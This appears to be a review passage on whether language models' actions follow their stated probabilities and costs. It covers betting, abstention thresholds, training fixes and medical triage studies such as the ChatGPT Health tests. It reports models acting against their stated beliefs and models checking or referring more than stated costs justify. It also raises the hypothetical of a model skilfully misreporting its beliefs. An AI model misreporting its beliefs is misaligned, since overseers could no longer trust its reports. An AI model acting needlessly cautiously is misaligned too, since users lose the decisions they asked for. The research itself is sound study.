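Betting gives a more direct test of whether a model acts on the belief it states. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, then showed them market odds and asked them to bet. A model should bet on an event if it gave a higher probability than the market odds imply. Each model bet in line with its stated belief at most 79 percent of the time, and several bet against it more often than not. Most of the models had bet correctly on a coin toss, so they could do the task when the probability was obvious.

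Even if the market odds changed the models' beliefs, that would not easily explain these results. A model that moved its belief part of the way towards the market would bet less, but still on the same side. The models also made nearly the same choices when the researchers changed how much risk the models should accept. Pal and colleagues conclude that the bets were consistent with each other but not with the stated probabilities, which supports the suspicion that something other than those probabilities drove the bets.

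The models did less badly in the other tests. Given a search tool that always returned the right answer, most models used it more often when their confidence was low, though the relationship was only moderate. Across all the experiments, better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent (average correlation 0.17).

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used made-up data for which they could calculate the correct probability. They divided the loss from each decision into two parts. The first is the extra loss from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. The second is the loss from the model's actual choice minus the loss from the choice its stated probability implies. This second part is negative when the actual choice is better than the implied one, which may mean that the model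 acted on a belief other than the one it stated.

With moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 made no costly errors on the simplest problems at any of nine thresholds. On harder problems, most of its losses came from wrong probabilities. Without reasoning, it lost much more by choosing actions that did not fit its stated probabilities. To find out why, Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose the best action with reasoning, and did so 87 to 90 percent of the time without it. GPT-5.5 can therefore apply stated costs to a given probability, at least in simple problems, if it reasons first.

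Newer models can also be too cautious. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on when to rely on an unreliable partner, when to check the partner's work and when to take over, with all costs stated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97 percent of 324 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62 percent. In 32 scenarios where checking cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 checked anyway in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Checking a partner's work differs from declining a question, but the results show that current models do not always underestimate the cost of mistakes.

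### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks to support their argument that tests reward guessing. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". RiskEval uses questions from GPQA and HLE, which were among the nine, so the models faced questions whose usual scoring makes guessing the best policy. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

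In their follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject this useful change. Similarly, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on these questions than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

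One remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. A recent "net score" gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence. But one fixed penalty cannot suit every use, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a false claim about how much weight a lift can carry.

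The 2025 paper's main proposal is to add a confidence target to each question in existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75 percent confident, and would state the matching penalty for a mistake, which is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A target of zero would tell the model to make its best guess. If the target is hidden, no model can be best for every target unless it is always right, because a model that guesses will win at low penalties and lose at high ones. If the target is stated, a single model could do well at every target by adjusting how often it answers.

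The proposal would give developers a reason to build models that respond to penalties, but stating a target may not be enough to make existing models do so. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that the four leading models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75 and 90 percent they all scored worse than a model that never answered.

### More abstention without more attention to the penalty

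*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested the proposal on small open models, mainly 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the threshold, so the models did not have to derive it from a penalty. In some prompts, an extra line told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". For the last row of the table, a program asked each model whether its answer was true, corrected the resulting probability using known outcomes, and applied the threshold itself.

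| Share of questions declined | No threshold stated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Program applies the threshold | – | 54% | 83% | 96% |

Abstention rose from 20 to 91 percent at the 75 percent threshold mostly because the models responded to the extra line in the prompt, rather than because they had learned to weigh the risk. The line raised abstention even when the prompt stated no threshold, and without it the models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. Some versions of one model, OLMo 3, declined many questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which a model with fixed beliefs should never do.

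In another test, the prompt told the models how likely their answer was to be right. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the extra line in the prompt, they abstained only about 3 percentage points more often when the threshold rose from 50 to 90 percent. A model may therefore be able to apply a threshold to a probability it is given, but not to one it must estimate itself.

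When a program applies the threshold, raising the threshold never leads to more answers, but the score can still be poor. The researchers calibrated the probabilities on one set of questions and applied the same correction to another set about less widely known facts. At the 75 percent threshold, the program answered 29 percent of the new questions and scored worse than if it had never answered, because the corrected probabilities were too high for those questions.

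### Training a model to follow a stated target

During training, a developer can reward a model with the points it would earn at the confidence target stated in the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this with prompts that gave both the required confidence and the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model made about the same share of errors whatever the target. It reproduces the failure and traces it to how a common training method handles rewards.

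That method, GRPO, generates several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each reply's training signal is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are right and half are wrong. At a target of 50 percent, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the signals are +1 and −1. At a target of 90 percent, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the signals are again +1 and −1 despite the larger penalty.

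The same happens whenever a group contains only two of the three possible outcomes (right, wrong and abstain), and most groups contained only one or two. He and colleagues removed the division, which kept the effect of the penalty but allowed very large penalties to dominate training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training. This scaling does not change when answering is worthwhile, because it multiplies all three rewards by the same amount.

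Their diagnosis fits their own experiments, in which restoring the division made the model insensitive to the target again. It may not fully explain the earlier failure, because the 2025 paper gives PPO, a different method, as its default and mentions GRPO for only one version.

With the new method, a model with 4 billion parameters declined to answer about 19 percent of questions when the target was 10 percent and 49 percent when it was 90 percent, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 percent. A model trained in the ordinary way, with a reward only for right answers, hardly changed its behaviour as the target rose. This supports the view that training incentives affect guessing, although 81 percent accuracy is well short of the 90 percent target.

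The method worked less well for factual recall. On one set of hard factual questions, a larger version with 30 billion parameters was right 8 percent of the time when it had to answer. Its normalised score, averaged over targets from 0 to 90 percent, was −0.132. That was better than the ordinarily trained model's −0.309, but worse than the zero it would have scored by never answering.

A simpler alternative is to train the model to state its confidence and let a program apply the target. Over all the questions in the eight tests, the smaller model scored 0.235 with this method and 0.214 when trained to make the decision itself. The larger model scored 0.236 with the program and 0.261 without it. Training a model to make its own decisions therefore has no consistent advantage in score, though it saves the user from running a separate program.

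A trained habit of abstaining may also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a version of OLMo 3 trained on example decisions at two thresholds. At a threshold of 75 percent, which was not in its training, the model answered 1 percent of questions. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised this to more than 90 percent. Training on four thresholds made the model respond more sensibly to the threshold, but with the same request it still answered almost every question.

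## What error costs do language models assume in medical decisions?

In the experiments on ordering stock and answering questions, the prompt usually stated the cost of each kind of error. Patients who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital rarely state these costs, but its answers still strike some balance between missed emergencies and needless trips, even if nobody chose that balance. With enough answers, researchers can estimate the implied cost ratio, which is the ratio of error costs that best explains those answers.

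### Recovering a cost ratio from choices

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, and *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies one of their methods to language models. For a yes-or-no decision, it has four steps:

1. Describe each patient to the model and ask for the probability that the patient has the condition, without mentioning costs or actions.
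2. In a separate conversation, give the same description and ask for a decision.
3. Fit a curve that relates the chance of acting to the stated probability.
4. Find the probability *t* at which the model is equally likely to act and to hold back. This is its implied decision threshold, and the implied cost ratio is (1 − *t*)/*t*.

The curve has to allow for inconsistency, because a model may treat two patients differently after giving them the same probability. Yamin and colleagues use the logit model, in which

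log-odds of acting = *p* × cost of a miss − (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of acting divided by the chance of holding back, and the right-hand side is how much acting lowers the expected cost. Suppose the best-fitting costs are 20 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm. The model then acts on 29 percent of patients it gives a 5 percent probability, half of those at 9 percent and 92 percent of those at 20 percent. Its implied threshold is 1/11, so its implied cost ratio is 10.

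Only the ratio of the two costs is meaningful. The figures 20 and 2 are relative to the random variation in the choices, which the researchers set to 1 by convention. Costs of 200 and 20 with ten times as much variation would produce the same choices. The choices therefore can't reveal the absolute cost the model assigns to a miss, or distinguish a model that chooses erratically from one that assigns low costs to both errors.

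Even the cost ratio is uncertain if the model states few probabilities near the threshold. If a model never gives a probability between 1 and 9 percent, cost ratios of 15 and 90 lead to the same decisions.

### How the ratio depends on the stated probability

Suppose a model acts whenever the probability it relies on exceeds 20 percent, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 4, but it states probabilities only half as high. Researchers would see it start acting at a stated probability of 10 percent and infer a ratio of 9, mistaking its understated probabilities for extra caution.

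*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a model's stated probability sums up everything the model has inferred about a patient's condition. If it does, then someone who already knows that probability should not be able to predict the condition any better by also learning the model's decision. In all 16 combinations of four models and four diagnosis tasks, the decision added information. Including it reduced the prediction error by only about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout.

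A useful belief should also guide actions, so the researchers checked whether the models' choices shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. Only one of the 16 combinations, Llama on childhood fevers, clearly failed. Passing both tests would show that a model's choices look like those of some roughly rational decision-maker with the stated belief. It would not prove that the model held that belief, because a model that skilfully misreported its beliefs could also pass.

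Yamin and colleagues checked how much noise in the stated probabilities affected their cost ratios. Averaging five answers per patient instead of using one changed the typical ratio by less than 2 percent. Adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent changed it by at most 2.5 percent. These checks suggest that random errors have little effect, since they largely cancel out over many patients, but they do not rule out a consistent tendency to state probabilities that are too low or too high.

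### Four diagnosis tasks

The study of implied costs used data from the same four models and tasks. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. A model could classify the patient as having the condition, classify them as not having it, or defer. Deferral adds a third cost, so the fit gives two cost ratios, miss to false alarm and deferral to false alarm.

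The researchers also asked each model what the costs should be, for the task in general and for particular patients. They then calculated how often the model's choices matched the action with the lowest expected cost under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs fitted to its choices | Costs it stated in general | Costs it stated for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% |
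| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% |

The fitted costs explained 61 to 82 percent of the choices, and the stated costs explained 24 to 60 percent. The models tended to state higher cost ratios of misses to false alarms than their choices implied. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found similar gaps between general principles and particular choices outside medicine.

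The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers tested them on the same choices they had used to estimate them. The general question also asked what the costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinicians, and a model could answer that sensibly while using other costs in its own decisions. The low figures show that asking a model about costs is a poor way to predict its behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it misdescribes itself.

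A model's decisions can also closely match its fitted costs when it barely weighs costs at all. In several settings, models deferred almost every time, so the implied cost of deferral was close to zero. A model that always deferred would match perfectly. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 99 percent of the diabetes cases, but its stated costs explained its decisions in none of them.

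The wording of the decision prompt may have encouraged deferral. The first question was whether the model could make a decision about the patient, and the second was what it would decide if it had to. A "no" to the first question counted as deferral, but it may reflect uncertainty about the diagnosis rather than a judgment that further tests are worth their cost. The prompt didn't include any cost for further tests.

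Models became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even one they had given themselves in another conversation. Their own estimate adds no new evidence about the patient, so repeating it should not change their choices. But the implied cost of deferral rose, and the share of choices that matched the refitted costs increased to between 85 and 100 percent. The choices of GPT-5 with high reasoning matched in every case.

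Correcting a model's beliefs can therefore also change its implied costs. The researchers predicted how much each model's losses would fall if it received the correct probability and kept its old costs. These predictions correlated negatively with the actual improvements (−0.26). When the researchers instead used the costs fitted after the model had seen the probability, the correlation rose to 0.75. A hospital that adds a risk score to a chatbot's prompt can't assume that the chatbot will keep weighing the two kinds of error as it did before.

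Stating the costs in the prompt usually moved the implied ratios in the right direction. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target, although its ratio moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings, compared with 25 percent with minimal reasoning. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

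OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written patient cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). For each case, the service had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

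Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient reported someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to care, such as lack of insurance. Three doctors decided which level or levels were right. The service told the patient to go to the emergency department in only 31 of 64 clear emergencies (48 percent). In the other 33, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

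Those 64 emergencies are 16 versions of each of only four vignettes. The vignettes cover two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), each with and without test results.

| Vignette | Versions sent to the emergency department |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 3 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 1 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 |
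| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 |

The asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test, the service missed none of 128 versions of textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. The 48 percent figure therefore mostly reflects one asthma patient and can't be used as an estimate for emergencies in general.

The service was also too cautious with mild cases. It told 65 percent of the patients who could have stayed at home to seek care, usually by booking an appointment, but sent none of them to the emergency department. A choice among four levels involves three thresholds, each with its own cost ratio. ChatGPT Health seemed to have a low threshold for recommending a doctor and a high one for recommending the emergency department, so a single cost ratio would not describe both. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest instead that it was biased towards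 the middle of the scale.

### Disputes about the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not match how people usually discuss health with ChatGPT, and called it "a misleading reflection" of real performance. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly, so the service would probably not do better with them. But real patients can answer follow-up questions, which the test prompt did not allow the service to ask.

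*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six other models, using one version of each vignette. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, but in the original data it had missed one of the four emergencies among those versions. They varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answer. In the free-text conditions, two language models assigned each reply to one of the four levels.

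| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, A to D | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter, A to D | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

With the original prompt, every miss was on the asthma vignette without test results. In the rewritten free-text condition, every reply scored as a miss was assigned to the 24-to-48-hour level. Many of these replies recommended a same-day visit, and the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high, but assigning a reply to one of four levels leaves out that condition.

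Free text can also make models look better. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Each format produces a new reply, so these results can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

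The right answer for the asthma patient is also disputed. The clinician who checked the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the patient clearly needed the emergency department. That is one opinion against those of three doctors who had consulted published guidelines, but most of the original misses came from this case. If seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours is acceptable for this patient, the service's apparent reluctance to refer largely disappears.

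*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the same vignettes. A simple classifier could identify the emergencies almost perfectly from the activity on the patient's description, whether the prompt asked for a letter or free text. It did less well just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that some information about urgency had less influence on the answer than it should have. Free text raised the accuracy of the smallest model by 17 percentage points and lowered that of a larger one from the same family by 10.

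An implied cost ratio therefore depends on the prompt and answer format as well as the model. A hospital that measures the ratio with yes-or-no questions can't assume that the same ratio will hold when the model gives patients advice in paragraphs.

### Did the service misjudge the risk or the costs?

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the vignettes to test whether the missed emergencies came from poor medical judgment or from how the two kinds of error were weighed against each other. They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning, giving 18 configurations. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one conversation and for a yes-or-no answer in another.

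The main analysis covers 576 cases, including the 64 emergencies. It leaves out 384 cases for which the doctors accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours. In the 576 cases, ChatGPT Health had caught 48 percent of the emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10 percent of the other cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12 to 28 percent of the other cases.

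All the models ranked the cases well. Those in the main comparison, including GPT-5-mini, gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues conclude that the differences in performance came mostly from how the systems balanced the two errors, and that much of the service's failure reflects an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals.

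The small number of vignettes weakens that conclusion. A model can get a high ranking score by doing little more than placing two scenarios above most of the others. A different answer on a single vignette can raise or lower a model's catch rate by 25 percentage points.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 1,248 cases, 640 of which they classed as emergencies. The ranking scores were still high, at 88 to 94 percent for the models in the main comparison. But in 448 of those emergencies, the doctors would also have accepted a visit within 24 to 48 hours. A system that recommended such a visit made no error by the original standard, but the repeated analysis used a wider definition of emergency and counted it as a miss.

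A preference against referrals also can't explain the whole gap. A system that changes only its cost ratio moves along a curve set by its probabilities, so it can't catch more emergencies while raising fewer false alarms. ChatGPT Health was below the curve for GPT-5-mini. At the same rate of false alarms, decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies, and no single threshold applied to those probabilities would produce ChatGPT Health's results. Either ChatGPT Health's probabilities were worse than GPT-5-mini's, or its choices did not follow consistently from its own probabilities.

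When GPT-5-mini was told in the prompt that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, it caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies without raising more false alarms. If the prompt had changed only how bad the model considered a miss, false alarms would normally have risen too, so the prompt probably also made the model's choices fit its probabilities more closely.

The comparison between ChatGPT Health and GPT-5-mini has other weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The version of ChatGPT Health in the original study is no longer available, and OpenAI has not published the service's instructions or safeguards. The service had to choose among four levels of urgency, whereas the models answered yes or no. Still, the service's published decisions agreed more closely with GPT-5-mini's than with those of any other model in the study, which supports using GPT-5-mini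 as a stand-in.

Differences in error rates between models can come mainly from skill rather than from how the models weigh each kind of error. A newer paper, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, reports 150 responses from each of three models to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7 percent of responses and too much in 5.3 percent. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3 and 7.3 percent. If the only difference were that Grok gave less weight to missed emergencies, it should have recommended too much urgency less often than ChatGPT-5.5, but it did so slightly more often.

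### Default cost ratios

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues compared each model's decisions with its own stated probabilities to estimate how it acted when nobody stated any costs. This comparison does not require knowing which patients truly needed emergency care, so they could use all 1,248 cases, whatever the doctors had decided. A single probability threshold for each model and prompt generally reproduced 80 to 100 percent of the decisions.

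The default ratios varied widely between models, and between reasoning levels of the same model, from moderate to strong weighting of missed emergencies. A model with a cost ratio of 3 would refer patients whose probability of needing emergency care is above 25 percent, and one with a ratio of 20 would refer them above about 5 percent. A patient with a 10 percent probability would therefore get opposite advice from the two, even if both models estimated the same risk. A clinic that switches models or turns down the reasoning level to save money may change its referral policy without noticing.

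These defaults seem to conflict with the account of ChatGPT Health as reluctant to refer, because by this measure even GPT-5-mini gave misses more weight than false alarms. The two findings could both be right if the model's probabilities were too low. For example, a model that refers patients when their chance of needing emergency care is above 9 percent treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. It still would not refer the asthma patient if it put that patient's chance at 5 percent. The fault would lie in its probability estimate, and raising the cost ratio would only compensate for it.

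The researchers found that most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, although the models ranked patients well. Alternatively, ChatGPT Health may have had instructions or safeguards that made it less willing to refer than GPT-5-mini on its own. The published data can't show which explanation is right, but a low catch rate alone does not show that a system gives little weight to missed emergencies.

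### Telling the model which error is worse

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues also gave the models seven cost ratios, from a miss being 100 times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse. They then calculated the ratio implied by the new decisions. With reasoning switched on, GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.

The smaller models, GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models with none, hardly changed their thresholds. They kept referring patients readily even when the prompt said that false alarms were much worse than missed cases. This could look safe in a test with only one set of costs, because a high catch rate there does not show whether a model can adjust when the costs change.

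At every reasoning level, the cost ratios implied by Claude Fable 5's and Claude Sonnet 5's decisions moved in the same direction as the stated ratios but varied less, especially at the extremes. A model that doesn't fully apply an instruction to treat a needless visit as ten times as bad as a missed emergency may protect patients from a careless or malicious prompt. But the same behavior would be a problem for users with legitimate but unusual costs. A clinic that wants a miss to count 100 times as much as a needless visit, for example, would get fewer referrals than it asked for. The experiment doesn't show why the implied ratios varied less than the stated ones.

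The prompt listed a numerical cost for each error, described the model as trained in decision analysis, and told it to minimise the expected cost. Results were similar when the prompt gave the matching probability threshold instead of the costs. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues recommend stating priorities in ordinary language, but their results mainly support stating them as numbers with an explicit instruction to use them. A looser request, such as "be careful not to miss anything serious", would need to be tested separately.

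Models may have responded more strongly to stated costs in the emergency referral study than in the diagnosis study because they were newer, because the instructions were different, or because the task was simpler, with no option to defer. RiskEval also stated numerical penalties, but the models it tested hardly changed how often they answered. A model that responds to stated costs when making emergency referrals may therefore not do so in another task.

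### Setting the cut-off from reviewed cases

A hospital can choose the cut-off that would have given the lowest error cost on cases its doctors have already reviewed, instead of relying on the model's response to a prompt. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues chose a cut-off this way for each model in their study.

Suppose the hospital considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the hospital should refer patients whose probability is above 17 percent. If the model's probabilities tend to be too low, the best cut-off may be 8 percent, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 11.5. The hospital could have a program apply the 8 percent cut-off, or tell the model that a miss is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

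Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest both options, but the program is more dependable. It applies the cut-off exactly, while a model may respond weakly to the stated ratio or not at all. Putting 11.5 in the prompt also hides the hospital's actual judgment that the ratio should be 5. Someone who later reads the prompt could mistake 11.5 for the hospital's medical priorities, when it is partly a correction for the model's low probabilities. The hospital should record its judgment and the correction separately.

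Either way, it has to choose the cut-off again when the model changes, since an update that corrects the probabilities would make the old adjustment too cautious. A change in the mix of patients can have the same effect. In the main set of vignettes, 11 percent of the cases were emergencies. If the share is lower among people who consult a chatbot, a stated probability of 8 percent may correspond to a smaller real risk, and using the same cut-off would send too many of them to hospital.

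The reviewed cases must also include enough different emergencies. The emergencies in Yamin, Kelly and colleagues' main analysis came from only two scenarios, and adding more versions of the same asthma attack would provide little evidence of how the cut-off would work for heart attacks or sepsis. They also chose their cut-offs and measured the results on the same vignettes, so the results are likely to be better than a hospital would get with new patients.

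## What makes a model's actions follow from its beliefs and the stated costs?

If a hospital's chatbot hardly responds to stated costs, the hospital can ask it only for a probability and have a program apply the cut-off. The same approach works for order quantities and other numbers. A developer can also change how software turns a model's output into a single number, or train the model to apply the costs itself.

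### Calculating the action outside the model

Suppose a shop asks a language model ten times for a plausible figure for next week's demand and gets 80, 95, 100, 110, 120, 125, 130, 150, 180 and 260. A unit short costs the shop 9 and a unit left over costs 1, so the critical fractile is 0.9. A program can treat the ten figures as equally likely and work out the average cost of each possible order size.

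| Order | Average units short | Average units left over | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 (the mean) | 18.5 | 18.5 | 185 |
| 180 | 8 | 53 | **125** |
| 220 | 4 | 89 | **125** |
| 260 | 0 | 125 | **125** |
| 300 | 0 | 165 | 165 |

Between 180 and 260, each extra unit raises the cost by 1 in nine of the ten cases and lowers it by 9 in the tenth, so the average cost stays the same. The 0.9 quantile of ten samples can therefore lie anywhere between the ninth and tenth samples. Under the convention used for the traveller's drives, it is the lower end, 180.

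Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *LLM-SAA*. With ten samples, the best order is the ninth-smallest sample for any fractile between 0.8 and 0.9, and the largest sample for any fractile above 0.9. The program would therefore order 260 units whether the fractile was 0.91 or 0.99. Even if the model samples from the right distribution, next week's demand has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding all ten samples. A shop that wants to run out in only 1 percent of weeks needs at least 99 samples.

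Alternatively, the model can describe the whole distribution in one reply. If it gives a bell curve with a mean of 135 and a standard deviation of 50, the 0.9 quantile is 199. This avoids the gap between samples but imposes a shape on the distribution. Under this curve, the chance of demand above 260 is less than 1 percent, although one of the ten samples was that high.

The SAA in LLM-SAA stands for sample average approximation, the standard name for choosing the action that would be best if a sample were the whole distribution. Baek, Chen and colleagues tested the method on 300 kinds of trousers sold by H&M. Four language models each read a product's description, and the descriptions and sales figures of 100 other products, then stated a mean and standard deviation for that product's weekly demand. A program then calculated orders for fractiles from 0.01 to 0.99.

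The baseline forecast ignored the description and used the combined demand figures of all 300 products. Averaged over the fractiles, the language models did about as well as this crude forecast, but they did much better at the worst fractile for each product. The program guaranteed that orders would rise with the fractile, but the quality of those orders still depended on the models' beliefs.

Another of their tests involved choosing two of ten kinds of sushi to offer customers in Japan. GPT-4o read descriptions of various people and ranked the ten kinds as each person might, and a program chose the best pair for those rankings. The choices achieved 96 percent of the best possible customer satisfaction, compared with 71 percent for choices based on random rankings. Yet the random rankings were slightly closer to the truth by Wasserstein distance, a common measure of how far apart two distributions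 are. A firm that plans to act on a model's forecasts should therefore judge them by how good the resulting decisions are. It may not need a model if it can collect a little data, since choices based on the rankings of just 15 real people achieved 98 percent.

### When the model also supplies the utilities

In LLM-SAA, the user states the costs. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, describe a system for users who state only a goal, such as a farmer who wants to plant the fruit that will earn the most. It has four steps:

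1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the result, with a few possible values for each.
2. The model rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program converts the ratings into probabilities.
3. The program draws combinations of values. The model ranks pairs of an action and a set of circumstances by how well they would serve the goal, and a statistical method turns the rankings into utilities.
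4. The program calculates the expected utility of each action and picks the highest.

The fruit test had 120 problems, one for every group of two or more fruits from a list of seven. DeLLMa, running on GPT-4, picked the most profitable fruit in 73 percent of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right in 33 percent when asked directly, and random guessing would have been right in about 30 percent.

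The 120 problems all depend on the same seven results from one year, so the size of the gain is less certain than the number of problems suggests. Knowing only which fruit did best would have been enough to solve 63 of them. The probabilities also contributed little. In a version with fewer samples, treating every value as equally likely lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 60 to 58 percent. Most of the benefit seems to have come from making the model compare fruits under specific circumstances.

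The final calculation is only as good as the utilities. The models' preferences between pairs matched those of human annotators, who were the researchers, 65 to 70 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 77.5 percent of the time. DeLLMa's records let a user inspect and correct the utilities, which is harder with a bare recommendation.

An outside calculation also loses any information that the model left out of its stated belief but would have used in its own choice. The calculation can still improve decisions overall. It did so for most models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, where a program applied the threshold rule to their stated confidence. An ordering rule that used a model's estimates also improved decisions in stable markets, but when deliveries were lost, the model did better by choosing the order itself.

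### Choosing which number to read out

Ordinary text generation returns something close to a model's most likely number, which is the best answer only if all wrong answers are equally bad. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model guessing how many stars a customer gave a keyboard. The model assigns a 30 percent chance to one star, 30 percent to three stars and 40 percent to five stars. The last column of the table adds a lopsided loss, in which each star too many is penalized three times as much as each star too few.

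| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Average error in stars | Average loss if overrating is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 30% | 2.2 | **2.2** |
| 3 stars | 30% | **1.4** | 2.6 |
| 5 stars | **40%** | 1.8 | 5.4 |

Lukasik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and reported their mean or median, depending on the error measure. On Amazon reviews, this reduced average error by 4 percent for the smallest PaLM 2 model and by 1 percent for the largest. The benefit shrank because larger models tended to concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which brings the mode, median and mean closer together.

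The researchers tested only symmetric error measures and a ranking score. A user with lopsided costs could take a different quantile of the same samples, but would have to be careful with sharpening, which the researchers used to improve their results. Sharpening gives likely answers extra weight, which can improve an estimate of the centre while removing the spread that a cautious user needs. In the keyboard example, their setting would raise the probability of five stars from 40 to 61 percent, and the best answer under the lopsided loss would then be three stars instead of one.

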